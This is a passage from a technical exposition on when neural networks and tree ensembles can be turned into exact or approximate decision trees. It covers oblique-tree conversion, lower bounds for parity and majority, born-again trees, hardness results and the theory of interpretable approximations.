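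For some smooth networks, no finite oblique tree gives the same output on every input. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a network applies a sigmoid unit to each of two features and outputs "yes" when the two values add up to more than 1.2. Where both features are positive, the border between "yes" and "no" is a curve. It contains infinitely many inputs, all with a sum of exactly 1.2 and therefore the output "no". In a finite oblique tree, two of these inputs would share a leaf, which would also contain the point halfway between them. But the sum at that point is above 1.2, so the network's output there is "yes".

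Monke and colleagues state that their conversion is exact only when the activation functions are piecewise linear. They make an exception for the last layer, where the activation function can be applied after the tree has produced its linear formula. A sigmoid there doesn't affect a two-class label, because its output exceeds 0.5 exactly when its input is positive.

### Two kinds of pruning

Aytekin distinguishes between removing branches that no input can reach, which always preserves an exact match, and removing branches that no training example reached, which may not.

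To illustrate it, he trained a small network to compute y = x² from 5,000 examples with x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its four hidden units used leaky ReLU, a variant that multiplies negative sums by a small number (0.3 here) instead of replacing them with 0. The full tree has 16 leaves. Many tests are redundant, such as asking whether x is below 0.32 after establishing that it is below −1.16. Removing these leaves a tree with five leaves:

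| Range of x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

Apart from rounding, these five formulas are the network, including outside the range of the training data.

Monke and colleagues' program, RENTT, prunes the tree by running a set of inputs through the network, recording the activation patterns that occur, and building only the branches for those patterns. This makes larger networks manageable. One of their networks, which classifies forest cover, has 96 hidden units and so up to 2⁹⁶ patterns, but RENTT builds branches for at most as many patterns as there are inputs in the set.

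The RENTT paper compares RENTT with the method of Nguyen and colleagues on three small data sets. It extrapolates the trends to estimate that, for a network with 10,000 hidden units, RENTT would take between 3 and 30 minutes and need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory, while the older method would take around 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. The two methods are not quite comparable, because much of RENTT's saving comes from leaving branches out.

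The pruned tree is no longer an exact match. It reproduces the network on every input whose activation pattern occurred in the data, which is more than a sample match guarantees, but it has no path for an input with a new pattern and so cannot classify it. Monke and colleagues say that one could add the missing path when such an input arrives, but this requires keeping the original network. Pruning only the impossible patterns preserves the exact match but takes considerably more time and memory.

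### Does the tree remove the black box?

Aytekin argues that the conversion helps to tackle the "black-box nature" of neural networks, and his x² example supports this because readers can find the network's faults in the table of five formulas. The thresholds are not mirror images of each other, so the network has not learned that x² is symmetrical. At x = 10, which is beyond the training data, the network outputs about 31.9 instead of 100.

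But this network has a single feature, so every weighted sum reduces to a threshold on that feature. Aytekin's other example classifies points in two interlocking half-moons, and a typical test is whether −0.98x − 0.49y + 0.95 is positive. With two features we can still draw the regions. Aytekin draws them and finds that some contain no training data. If a lender used 30 features and a network of 96 units, each full path would have 96 tests, each with 30 weights and a constant. Those 2,976 numbers would be too many for anyone to use as a reason for refusing a loan.

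Monke and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own trees, which they call "too complex to understand", so they summarise the trees using the linear formula at each leaf. The formula's weights give the exact change in the network's output per unit change in each feature within that leaf's region. For a network trained to compute 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, their method recovered the expected effect of 4 for x₁.

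This is useful, but it does not require a tree. We can get the same formula for any one input by running that input through the network, noting which units are active and multiplying the matrices. The tree adds a full list of the regions and their borders, which can grow exponentially. So the claim holds for very small networks with one or two features. For larger networks, which people already can't read, the conversion mostly produces a much bigger tree that is also unreadable.

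A tree that matches a network can also be faster to run, which is useful even if nobody understands the tree. Aytekin's half-moon tree needs only 8.2 multiplications and additions per input on average, compared with 25 for the network, although it stores 39 numbers, compared with the network's 15.

### Matching the label and matching the score

Most classifiers compute a score before they choose a class, and a tree can match the class on every input without matching the score. In the thermometer network, the alarm score is 0 until the readings differ by 2 degrees and then rises steadily. A tree that reproduces the score must split at a difference of 2, while a tree that reproduces only the class needs to split only at 3. Aytekin's conversion reproduces both the score and the class because its leaves contain formulas.

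Trees with a constant at each leaf are more limited. If a bank's score rises steadily with income and the bank approves anyone earning above 30,000, a tree with one test can match every decision, but no finite tree of this kind can match the score, because it takes infinitely many values. Over a finite feature space, a complete tree can match the score too, because it can store a score for each input instead of a class. *LIMEtree* fits its trees to probabilities rather than labels because a label leaves out how confident the classifier was. For example, an image classifier might choose "Labrador retriever" with a probability of 49%, just ahead of "golden retriever" at 48%, or choose "Siberian husky" with a probability of 98%.

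Kumar shows how much the two goals can differ, though for the reverse problem, in which a neural network imitates an axis-aligned tree. He considers ReLU networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. He measures complexity by Radon total variation, which describes how much a function bends and corresponds to the smallest weights with which such a network can represent it.

A tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a box, and by this measure a jump is infinitely complex. With one feature, if we replace the jump with a ramp of width ε, the slope rises from 0 to 1/ε and then returns to 0. The total change in slope is 2/ε, which grows without limit as the ramp gets steeper. Kumar proves that the measure is also infinite for boxes with any number of features. So a network of this kind with a fixed limit on its complexity cannot approximate the tree's 0-or-1 output as closely as we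 like.

Matching the tree's labels is much easier. Kumar constructs a smooth score of finite complexity that equals 1 everywhere in the box and drops below 1 outside it, so the rule "score at least 1" recovers the box exactly. The construction is delicate because any error that pushes the score even slightly below 1 inside the box changes the label.

Making this score fall more steeply brings it closer to the tree's output. If λ is the steepness, the average gap between the two shrinks as a power of 1/λ that depends on how many inputs lie near the edge of the box. But the main term in Kumar's upper bound on the complexity grows as λᵈ, where d is the number of features, so with five features, doubling the steepness multiplies that term by 32.

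Kumar also trained networks on a five-feature box. As the number of hidden units rose from 8 to 256, a weight-based estimate of complexity rose from 24.1 to 374.8. Choosing a better threshold after training could substantially improve the match with the box without changing the network or its scores.

Very different scores can produce identical labels. This does not limit how well a tree can imitate a network. But even if a tree matches every decision the bank makes, a refused applicant cannot learn from it whether their score was just below the cutoff or far below it.

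## How large an exact tree must be, and what it costs to find

With yes/no features, every classifier has an exact tree, but that tree may need a separate leaf for every possible input. This happens with parity, which outputs 1 if an odd number of features are yes and 0 otherwise.

### Parity needs a leaf for every input

A tree that matches parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) on every input of n binary features needs 2ⁿ leaves, which is 1,048,576 for 20 features. Changing any one feature changes the parity. If a path left out a feature, two inputs that differ only in that feature could reach the same leaf and get the same label, which would be wrong for one of them. Every path must therefore test all n features, so only one input can reach each leaf.

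A small neural network can compute the same function. Take units that output 1 if their weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Put n of them in the first layer, and let unit k output 1 when at least k of the features are 1. If s features are 1, then units 1 to s output 1 and the rest output 0. A final unit computes

u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄ + …,

which is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. For 20 features, this takes 21 units and 420 weights, each of them 1 or −1.

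The lower bound applies only to axis-aligned splits. An oblique tree can test whether the sum of the features is at least k, so it needs one leaf for each possible sum. For 20 features, that is 21 leaves and a depth of five.

### A small tree for parity is barely better than guessing

Allowing some errors hardly reduces the size of the tree. Suppose all 2ⁿ inputs are equally common, and consider a leaf whose path leaves some feature untested. We can pair the inputs in that leaf so that the two in each pair differ only in that feature. One has an odd number of 1s and the other an even number, so the leaf's label is wrong for exactly half of its inputs.

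A leaf can do better only if its path tests all n features, and then it contains a single input. A tree with L leaves has at most L leaves like this, so at least 2ⁿ − L inputs lie in leaves that are wrong half the time. The tree's error is therefore at least

(1 − L/2ⁿ)/2.

With 20 features, a tree with 1,000 leaves has an error of at least 49.95%, compared with 50% for a tree with one leaf. Reducing the error to 10% takes at least 838,861 leaves.

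For any sample of 1,000 inputs, the theorem on finite samples guarantees a tree with at most 1,000 leaves that matches the classifier on that sample, but the tree's fidelity over the feature space is at most 50.05%.

The bound depends on the distribution of inputs. If 19 of the 20 features are nearly always 0, a tree that tests only the remaining feature can match the classifier on nearly every input.

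### Which classifiers can become trees without exponential growth

De Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, study when one kind of classifier can replace another without changing any answer. They consider classifiers with yes/no features and two classes, and define two relations between a kind A and a kind B:

- There is a polynomial-time translation from A to B if a single algorithm turns every classifier of kind A into an equivalent one of kind B, in time polynomial in the size of the original.
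- There is a polynomial-space translation from A to B if every classifier of kind A has an equivalent of kind B whose size is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the original, however long it takes to find.

Size here means the number of nodes in a tree or forest, or the number of connections in a network, plus the bits needed to store any weights. A polynomial-time translation is also a polynomial-space translation, because an algorithm's running time limits the size of its output. If no polynomial-space translation exists, a better algorithm cannot help, because for some classifiers even the smallest equivalent exceeds polynomial size.

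Decision trees are the least compact of the eleven kinds of classifier that de Colnet and Marquis compare. Each of the other ten can represent any tree with at most polynomial growth in size, but translating any of the ten into a tree can require more than polynomial growth. The table gives an example for four of the ten.

| Kind of classifier | How it produces a class | Example that needs an exponentially large tree |
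|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Trees vote | Majority of the features |
| Boosted trees | Trees vote with different weights | Majority of the features |
| Network of threshold units | Layers of weighted sums | Parity |
| Set of rules | "Yes" if at least one rule applies | Many separate two-condition rules |

Majority is the bank's classifier with more features. With 21 features, it approves anyone with at least 11 yeses. A forest of 21 one-test trees can compute this, because each tree can vote according to its own feature. A single tree has to keep testing until it has found either 11 yeses or 11 noes, since until then the remaining features could still decide the outcome. The order of the tests doesn't matter because the features are interchangeable. Counting the possible sequences of answers gives

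2 × C(21, 10) = 705,432 leaves,

where C(21, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 things from 21. The forest has 42 leaves in total. For three features the same calculation gives 2 × C(3, 1) = 6, the size of the bank's tree.

A short set of rules can also require a very large tree, which is perhaps more surprising because people usually find rules as easy to read as trees. Suppose a bank flags a payment if it meets both conditions of any one of 20 rules, and no two rules share a condition. There are 2²⁰ ways for a payment to meet exactly one condition of every rule, and the bank flags none of these payments. No two of them can reach the same leaf. Any two differ on some rule, where one meets only the first condition and the other meets only the second. If they reached the same leaf, the path to it could not have tested either condition, because either test would have separated them. A payment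 that met both conditions but otherwise matched one of the two would then reach that leaf as well, even though the bank flags it. Each of the 2²⁰ payments therefore needs its own leaf, so an exact tree for these 20 rules has more than a million leaves.

A weighted vote of many trees must also grow exponentially with n to compute parity. De Colnet and Marquis prove this by rewriting each tree as a weighted sum with one term per leaf, where the term is 1 if the input satisfies every test result on the path to that leaf and 0 otherwise. The ensemble's output then depends only on whether the weighted sum of all these terms passes a threshold. Mikael Goldmann proved in 1997 that computing parity this way takes at least ¼(4/3)ⁿᐟ² terms once n is large enough.

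De Colnet and Marquis studied translating one kind of classifier into another because an algorithm that explains the second kind can then be used to explain the first. Earlier work had examined nine kinds of question about a classifier and its decisions. All nine can be answered in polynomial time for trees but are NP-hard for forests, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can answer them for forests unless P = NP. An equivalent tree would therefore be very useful to anyone with a forest to explain, but for some forests that tree is too large to build.

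These are worst-case results. The trees in a trained forest often test the same few features, so their votes may combine into a function much simpler than a majority vote over 21 separate features.

### Born-again trees

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, present an algorithm that takes a forest and finds the smallest single tree that matches it on every input. "Smallest" can mean the least depth or the fewest leaves. For depth, it works as follows:

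1. Collect every threshold used in the forest. These thresholds cut the feature space into boxes called cells, and the forest gives the same class throughout each cell. The new tree needs no other thresholds.
2. Define a region as a box made of neighbouring cells. If the forest gives all of them the same class, a single leaf is enough and the depth is 0.
3. Otherwise, consider each threshold that cuts the region into two smaller regions. If Φ(R) is the least depth needed for region R, then Φ(R) = min [1 + max(Φ(left part), Φ(right part))], where the minimum is over the thresholds.
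4. Store the result for each region, so that the algorithm never has to solve the same one twice.

This approach is called dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining stored answers to smaller ones. If the bank's classifier is a forest of three one-test trees, it has eight cells and 27 regions. Any first test splits the feature space into two regions that each need a tree of depth two, so the algorithm finds that the whole space needs a tree of depth three.

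The number of regions grows very quickly. Ten features with three thresholds each give about a million cells and ten billion regions. The algorithm skips many of these because a region never needs a deeper tree than a region that contains it. As we move a threshold to the right, the left part grows and the right part shrinks, so the depth needed on the left never falls and the depth needed on the right never rises. The best threshold is where the two depths cross, and a binary search can find it without trying every threshold. This shortcut doesn't work for minimising the number of leaves, so that takes longer.

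Vidal and colleagues tested the algorithm on six data sets, using forests of ten trees, each at most three levels deep. They first sorted continuous features into ten bins. The table shows averages over ten runs of the version that minimises leaves.

| Data set | Features | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the smallest exact tree | Seconds to find it | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
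| Breast cancer | 9 | 61.1 | 890.1 | 1,381 | 23.1 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12 | 46.7 | 37.1 | 0.10 | 11.4 |
| FICO (credit) | 17 | 47.3 | 39.2 | 0.23 | 12.0 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 8 | 42.6 | 11.9 | 0.01 | 6.4 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 53.7 | 169.7 | 17.95 | 30.7 |
| Seeds | 7 | 55.7 | 214.6 | 5.96 | 14.2 |

On three data sets, the exact tree was smaller than the forest it replaced. On the other three, it had three to fifteen times as many leaves as the forest. The breast cancer trees ranged from 321 to 1,717 leaves. The number of features is a poor guide to tree size, since FICO has the most features and one of the smaller trees.

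The last column shows the effect of removing every test that has no training example on one side. This shrinks the average breast cancer tree from 890 leaves to 23, so about 97% of its leaves copied the forest's behaviour on kinds of patient that did not occur in the training data. As with trees made from networks, this pruning preserves the match on the training data, but the pruned tree may differ from the forest on other inputs. In Vidal and colleagues' tests, pruning lowered average accuracy on new data only from 80.4% to 80.3%. This suggests that the removed leaves matter little for prediction, although similar accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity to the forest.

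Vidal and colleagues also prove that the smallest depth is never more than the sum of the depths of the forest's trees. One can build a tree of that depth by attaching a copy of the forest's second tree to every leaf of its first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf then fixes the vote of every tree in the forest. For ten trees of depth three, the limit is 30, but the depths found averaged between 6.0 and 12.5, depending on the data set.

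But these forests are small compared with the unemployment forest that Renard and colleagues tried to explain, which had 200 trees. The algorithm's running time also grows exponentially with the number of features. Vidal and colleagues offer a faster version that picks each test using a random selection of 1,000 cells, then uses an optimisation program to prove that every leaf is correct. Its trees are still exact and took 0.28 seconds on average to build, but they had about 20% more leaves than necessary. On a data set with 50 features and over 130,000 examples, it ran in under a minute.

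### Finding the tree is hard, and so is checking it

Finding the smallest exact tree for a forest is NP-hard, whether we measure size by number of leaves or by depth. Vidal and colleagues prove this using 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in which we must decide whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause is a statement such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true".

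A 3-SAT instance with k clauses can be turned into a forest with one tree for each clause and k − 1 trees that always vote "no". Each clause's tree tests the clause's three variables and votes "yes" if the clause holds. A majority of the 2k − 1 votes is k, so the forest outputs "yes" exactly when every clause holds. If no assignment satisfies every clause, the forest always outputs "no", and the smallest exact tree is a single leaf labelled "no". Otherwise, the smallest exact tree must have a "yes" leaf. A fast way to find the smallest exact tree would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

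The same proof shows that checking a proposed tree is hard. If we could quickly check whether a tree matches a forest on every input, we could solve 3-SAT by checking the tree whose single leaf is "no". So no known method can verify in polynomial time, for every forest, that even a small tree matches it exactly.

Comparing two trees is much easier. Each leaf covers a box, so two trees disagree somewhere if and only if a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other that has a different label. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each require at most a million pairwise checks. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) applies checks of this kind to sets of almost equally good trees for the same data. On COMPAS, the sets had 12,785 trees on average but only 641 different classifiers, because the other trees were the same classifiers with their tests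 arranged differently.

But even if we already have an exact tree, finding the smallest equivalent one is NP-hard, as McTavish and colleagues report from earlier work. Their method, which is practical for shallow trees, makes a table with one row for each leaf of the original tree and one column for each test. A cell is "yes" or "no" if the path to the leaf determines the test's result, and "unknown" otherwise. A program that finds optimal trees then searches for the smallest tree that classifies every row correctly, sending a row down both branches of any test whose result is "unknown" for that row.

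### Shrinking the forest instead

Much of the work since 2025 keeps the model as an ensemble and tries to make it smaller. McTavish and colleagues shrink each tree separately, then merge equivalent trees and add their weights, which preserves the ensemble's scores as well as its predicted classes. For ensembles of 100 trees of depth three, this took less than a second. It removed about 80% of the leaves on COMPAS, 22% on FICO and 3% on a breast cancer data set.

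Another approach allows the scores to change as long as the classes stay the same. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2025 method by Emine and colleagues that gives the trees new weights and drops those with a weight of zero. The method first finds weights that reproduce the original classes on a finite set of inputs, then searches the whole feature space for an input on which the old and new ensembles disagree. If it finds one, it adds that input to the set and repeats both steps. It stops when no such input exists, so the final ensemble gives the same class as the original for every input.

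*PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) extends this method by also creating new trees that can each replace several old ones. It allows the guarantee to cover only part of the feature space, leaving out inputs on which the original vote was close, inputs unlike the data, or both. For a FICO forest of 100 trees of depth two, an exact match required 58 trees, but three were enough when agreement was required only on inputs where the winning class led by more than 0.1. Three trees of depth two can always be combined into a single tree with at most 4³ = 64 leaves, so the narrower guarantee makes a readable tree possible.

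Akkerman and colleagues argue that close votes can be left out because equally accurate models often disagree about these inputs, so the original answer was somewhat arbitrary. That is a good reason if the goal is a smaller classifier to replace the old one. It is less convincing for a surrogate, because an applicant whom the bank only just refused may be especially likely to want an explanation, and the guarantee would not cover that decision. The method can also be slow. With both restrictions, compressing forests of 100 trees took between six seconds and seven and a half hours, depending on the data set.

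### Which classifiers have small exact trees

A classifier that depends on only k yes/no features has an exact tree with at most 2ᵏ leaves, however many other features there are. If five features out of 1,000 matter, 32 leaves are enough. Some classifiers that use every feature also have small trees. If a bank approves only applicants who pass all of 20 checks, the tree needs 21 leaves, because each failed check leads straight to a refusal. A tree with 21 leaves can also match any ordered list of 20 rules with one condition each, such as "if the applicant is bankrupt, refuse; otherwise, if they have a guarantor, approve; otherwise...".

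Parity, majority and large sets of separate two-condition rules provably have no small axis-aligned trees. The result for majority is the most worrying in practice, because many ordinary scoring systems add up points for different features and compare the total with a cutoff. When many features have similar point values, these systems have no small tree either.

Almost all possible classifiers need huge exact trees. With 20 yes/no features and two classes, there are 2^1,048,576 possible classifiers. A tree with L leaves has fewer than 4ᴸ possible shapes, at most 20ᴸ ways to choose its tests and 2ᴸ ways to label its leaves, so there are fewer than 160ᴸ such trees. For L = 140,000, this is about 2^1,025,000, so trees of that size can represent only a tiny fraction of the classifiers. However, training does not pick classifiers at random, and a trained classifier can have an exact tree with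 fewer than 40 leaves, as the FICO and COMPAS forests show.

When the exact tree is too large, a decision diagram, which is a tree whose branches can rejoin, may still be small. Vidal and Ferry note that such diagrams can compactly express parity-like patterns and counting rules. A parity diagram only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, so it needs 39 tests for 20 features, while a tree needs more than a million leaves. A majority diagram only has to track the numbers of yeses and noes so far, which takes 121 tests for 21 features. But a diagram does not shorten the reasons for individual decisions. With parity, changing any feature changes the class, so the only sufficient reason for a decision is the complete list of feature values.

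## Whether a shallow tree can come close

An approximate match may disagree with the classifier on a small share of inputs, which can allow a far smaller tree. No finite tree with axis-aligned splits matches the rule "x₁ is at least x₂" on every input, but a tree with 50 leaves can match it on 99% of inputs. Under a different distribution of inputs, every tree with 50 leaves disagrees with the rule on nearly half. So we need to know when a good approximate tree exists, which is a separate question from how long it takes to find one.

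### A staircase along the diagonal

Suppose (x₁, x₂) is uniformly distributed over the unit square. We can cut the square into k vertical strips of equal width by testing x₁. The diagonal rises by 1/k within each strip. We cut each strip horizontally at the midpoint of that rise, then label the lower part "yes" and the upper part "no".

This tree has 2k leaves and is wrong only in two small triangles per strip, one on each side of the horizontal cut. Each is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1/(2k), so its area is 1/(8k²). The total error is

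k × 2 × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

With 25 strips, the tree has 50 leaves and an error of 1%. Its depth is only six, because five tests are enough to find the right strip and one more makes the horizontal cut.

No other axis-aligned tree with 50 leaves can do better. Each leaf covers a box, and a box that contains a stretch of the diagonal of width ℓ also contains the whole square of side ℓ around that stretch. Half of that square belongs to each class, so the leaf is wrong on an area of at least ℓ²/2. The widths add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when the diagonal is divided equally among all L leaves, so the total error is at least 1/(2L). The staircase achieves exactly this error, so halving it takes twice as many leaves but only about one more level of depth.

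With more features, the number of leaves can grow much faster. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a general rate for n numerical features between 0 and 1. A tree with N nodes has an error of order V·N^(−1/n), where V is the total variation of the function. For a two-class classifier, V is the size of the border between the classes. At this rate, halving the error with ten features takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many nodes. The rate can be pessimistic, since for two features it is 1/√N, while the staircase's error shrinks as 1/N.

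### Inputs that crowd the border

Now suppose the inputs form k pairs along the diagonal. One input in each pair is at (t, t), where the rule gives "yes", and the other is just above it at (t, t + δ), where the rule gives "no". Each pair has a different t, and δ is smaller than the gap between neighbouring pairs. All 2k inputs are equally common.

List the inputs from bottom left to top right. Their labels alternate between "yes" and "no", and neither feature ever decreases along the list. A box that contains two of the inputs must therefore contain every input between them. So if m inputs reach a leaf, they form an unbroken run with alternating labels, and the leaf is wrong about at least (m − 1)/2 of them. Adding this up over L leaves gives at least (2k − L)/2 mistakes among 2k inputs, an error of at least

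1/2 − L/(4k).

With 1,000 pairs, a tree with 50 leaves is wrong at least 48.75% of the time, and reducing the error to 1% takes at least 1,960 leaves. With a million pairs, a tree with 50 leaves is wrong at least 49.998% of the time. The border is the same length in both cases, so no rate based only on V and the number of nodes can hold for every distribution.

This could happen at the bank that compares an applicant's savings with the loan. If applicants know the rule, many may ask for the largest loan their savings allow, while others' savings fall slightly short. A surrogate that worked well on earlier applicants could then do badly, even though the bank's rule had not changed.

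### Three possibilities

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask what can happen across all distributions at once. They take a two-class classifier and a set of permitted tests, and measure a tree by its depth. Their definitions are:

- The classifier is approximable if, for every distribution and every ε > 0, some finite tree built from the permitted tests has an error of at most ε.
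- It is interpretable if there is also a function r(ε) that limits the depth. For every distribution, a tree of depth at most r(ε) must be enough once ε is sufficiently small, and how small may depend on the distribution.
- It is uniformly interpretable if the limit r(ε) holds for every distribution and every ε, however large or small.

"Interpretable" is a technical term here. A classifier that needs trees of depth 500 can qualify, whether or not anyone could read them.

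Their main theorem assumes that the permitted tests have a finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the tests can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. For example, tests of the form "income above t" have VC dimension 1, because none of them gives "yes" for the lower of two incomes and "no" for the higher. Oblique splits on n features have VC dimension n + 1. For axis-aligned splits, the dimension grows only logarithmically with the number of features, as *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (2026) notes, although combinations of these tests can express far more than single tests.

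Under this assumption, exactly one of three things is true:

1. The classifier is not approximable.
2. It is approximable but not interpretable.
3. It is uniformly interpretable at constant depth, so a single number limits the depth for every distribution and every ε.

By the theorem, if any function of ε limits the depth, a constant does too. This is surprising because we might expect some classifiers to need a depth that grows like log(1/ε) under every distribution, and others a depth that grows like 1/ε. For tests of infinite VC dimension, Bressan and colleagues prove only that the depth in the third case grows at most logarithmically in 1/ε, and they leave open whether a constant is enough.

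The diagonal rule with axis-aligned splits belongs to the second case. It is approximable because a tree can cut the unit square into a grid of small squares and label those on or below the diagonal "yes" and the rest "no". The tree then errs only on inputs that lie above the diagonal by less than the side of a small square, and the probability of such inputs falls to zero as the grid gets finer. The logarithmic depth of the staircase applies to one distribution, but the paired inputs show that no fixed depth can guarantee an error of 40% or less for every distribution. By the proof of the theorem, this rules out interpretability.

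The tree may have to change with ε even when its depth stays constant. In an example from the paper, the inputs are whole numbers, the classifier picks out 0, and each permitted test checks whether the input is between 1 and some n. Suppose 0 has probability 1/2, 1 has probability 1/4, 2 has probability 1/8, and so on. One test is enough for any positive ε, but a smaller ε requires a larger n because the tree misclassifies every number above n.

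### One disk, three answers

Bressan and colleagues illustrate the three cases with a classifier that gives class 1 to inputs inside a disk of radius 1 and class 0 to the rest.

A tree that can only test x₁ cannot approximate the disk. The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 2) have the same x₁, so they always reach the same leaf, but only (0, 0) is in the disk. If each input occurs half the time, every such tree has an error of at least 50%.

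If the tree can use any oblique split, the disk is approximable. One way to build the tree is to take a large sample and give every input the class of its nearest neighbour in it. This divides the plane into regions with straight sides, which a tree of oblique splits can reproduce. But the disk is not interpretable, because the inputs may all lie in a very thin ring around its edge.

A count like the one for the diagonal confirms this. The inputs are 2k points around the circle, alternately on it and slightly outside it. The outside points are close enough to the circle that joining all 2k points in order gives a convex polygon. Each test is a straight line, which crosses the polygon at most twice, so a tree with L leaves and L − 1 tests cuts the polygon into at most 2(L − 1) stretches. All the inputs on a stretch reach the same leaf, so the tree gives them the same class, but their true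 classes alternate. The error is therefore at least 1/2 − (L − 1)/(2k), which approaches 50% as k grows.

The disk becomes uniformly interpretable if no inputs occur in a gap around it, between distances 1 and 1 + μ from the centre. A polygon whose edge runs inside this gap separates the classes perfectly, whatever the distribution, and a tree can test its sides one by one. For μ = 0.1, a regular polygon with eight sides fits, so eight tests are enough. For μ = 0.001, a regular polygon needs 71 sides, although the theorem treats both counts as constants.

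### Why there is nothing in between

The proof starts from a very weak requirement, that a tree do slightly better than guessing, which has an error of 50%. For a fixed small margin γ, there must be a depth d such that, for every distribution, some tree of depth d has an error of at most 1/2 − γ. If γ is 0.1, the error can be as high as 40%.

Suppose no such depth exists. Then for every depth, there is some distribution on which all trees of that depth are wrong more than 40% of the time. Let r(ε) be any proposed limit on the depth needed to reach error ε, and let εₙ = 0.4 × 2⁻ⁿ. For each n, we choose a distribution on which every tree with an error of at most 40% is deeper than r(εₙ). We then mix these distributions into one, giving the nth a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A tree with an error of at most εₙ on the mixture has an error of at most 40% on the nth distribution, so it must be deeper than r(εₙ).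 This is true for every n, so the proposed limit fails for arbitrarily small ε, and the classifier is not interpretable.

Now suppose that some depth d does meet the requirement. Bressan and colleagues turn the weak trees into accurate ones in four steps:

1. Take any finite set U of inputs, and imagine a game in which one player picks an input from U and the other picks a tree of depth at most d. The first player wins if the tree misclassifies the input. However the first player randomises, some tree loses at most 40% of the time. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there must then be a random mixture of trees that misclassifies each input in U with probability at most 40%.
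2. Draw several trees from this mixture and let them vote. Because the tests have a finite VC dimension, there is a number of trees R, which does not depend on U, for which some selection of at most R trees gives a correct majority on every input in U.
3. Combine the selected trees into a single tree that gives their majority vote, stacking them as Vidal and colleagues did with forests. The combined tree has depth at most Rd and matches the classifier on all of U.
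4. Choose U as a large random sample from the distribution of interest. Trees of depth at most Rd also have a finite VC dimension, so if the sample is large enough, every such tree has nearly the same error on the sample as under the distribution, to within ε. The combined tree makes no mistakes on the sample, so its error under the distribution is at most ε.

A smaller ε requires a larger sample but not a deeper tree. Because the depth is fixed, the last step can turn a match on the sample into an approximate match. The theorem about finite samples lets the tree grow with the sample, so it does not support this step.

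### How deep the guaranteed tree is

Bressan and colleagues also prove an explicit limit, which does not require a finite VC dimension. If trees of depth d always achieve an error of at most 1/2 − γ, then for every distribution and every ε there is a tree with an error of at most ε and a depth of at most

(d / (2γ²)) · log(1/(2ε)).

The proof grows the tree in phases. Each leaf gets the score √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of class 1 among the inputs that reach it. If the leaf is labeled with its more common class, its error rate is at most this score. Each phase replaces every leaf with a weak tree of depth at most d. That tree is chosen to work on the inputs that reach the leaf, reweighted so that both classes are equally common. The average score starts at no more than 1/2, and each phase multiplies it by at most 1 − 2γ². After m phases, the error is at most ½e^(−2mγ²), and solving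 for m gives the formula, where the logarithm is natural.

For d = 3, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is

(3/0.02) × ln 50 = 150 × 3.912 ≈ 587 tests.

Reading the logarithm as base 2 would give 847. The number of leaves in a complete tree of depth 587 has 177 digits. Each further halving of ε adds about 104 tests.

The limit is often very loose. An example is the majority rule for 21 yes/no features. At least 11 features agree with the majority on any input, so one-test trees, averaged over the features, are wrong at most 10/21 of the time. For every distribution, some feature therefore has an error of at most 10/21. This gives d = 1 and γ = 1/42, and for ε = 0.01 the formula gives a depth limit of 3,450. An exact tree has a depth of at most 21, because there are only 21 features to test.

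The constant in the main theorem can be even worse, because it depends on R, the number of trees that vote. The general bound on R uses a second VC dimension, which exchanges the roles of trees and inputs and can be exponentially larger than the first.

### What the theorem implies for a trained model

Almost any particular model that someone might want to explain falls trivially into the constant-depth case. A complete tree over n yes/no features has depth n and makes no errors under any distribution, so the constant is at most 30 for the lender with 30 features. Converting a fixed ReLU network to an oblique tree also gives a constant, which is at most 97 for two classes and 96 hidden units.

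On a computer, a finite tree can match even the diagonal rule exactly. If the two features are 32-bit whole numbers, the tree can find the exact value of each in 32 tests by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. An exact tree therefore needs a depth of at most 64, although it has billions of leaves.

So knowing that a trained model is "uniformly interpretable" barely helps us judge whether it has a readable surrogate. We need to know the constant, and depth alone may not show how large the tree is. Bressan and colleagues extend the theorem to other measures of complexity, including the size of an equivalent logical circuit, but the new constant is also unspecified. They do not address how to compute the trees or how much information about the classifier that would take.

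The theorem is more useful as a warning about guarantees. When a tree's splits cannot follow the classifier's border, a low error on one set of applicants does not guarantee a low error on every future set, because future applicants may cluster near that border. Finite precision or a gap between the classes makes a guarantee possible in principle, but the depth required may grow quickly as the precision increases or the gap narrows.

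### Short reasons and shallow trees

For classifiers with yes/no features and uniform inputs, we can get a more informative limit from the length of their sufficient reasons. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, call the features in such a reason a certificate. For each input, take the number of features in the shortest sufficient reason, then average this over all inputs. The result, C, is the classifier's average certificate complexity. For any ε, there is a tree with an error of at most ε and a depth of at most a constant times

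C²/ε⁹.

The number of features does not appear in the formula. If a classifier has thousands of features but a few usually determine each decision, a tree of limited depth can match it on most inputs, even if the relevant features differ between inputs.

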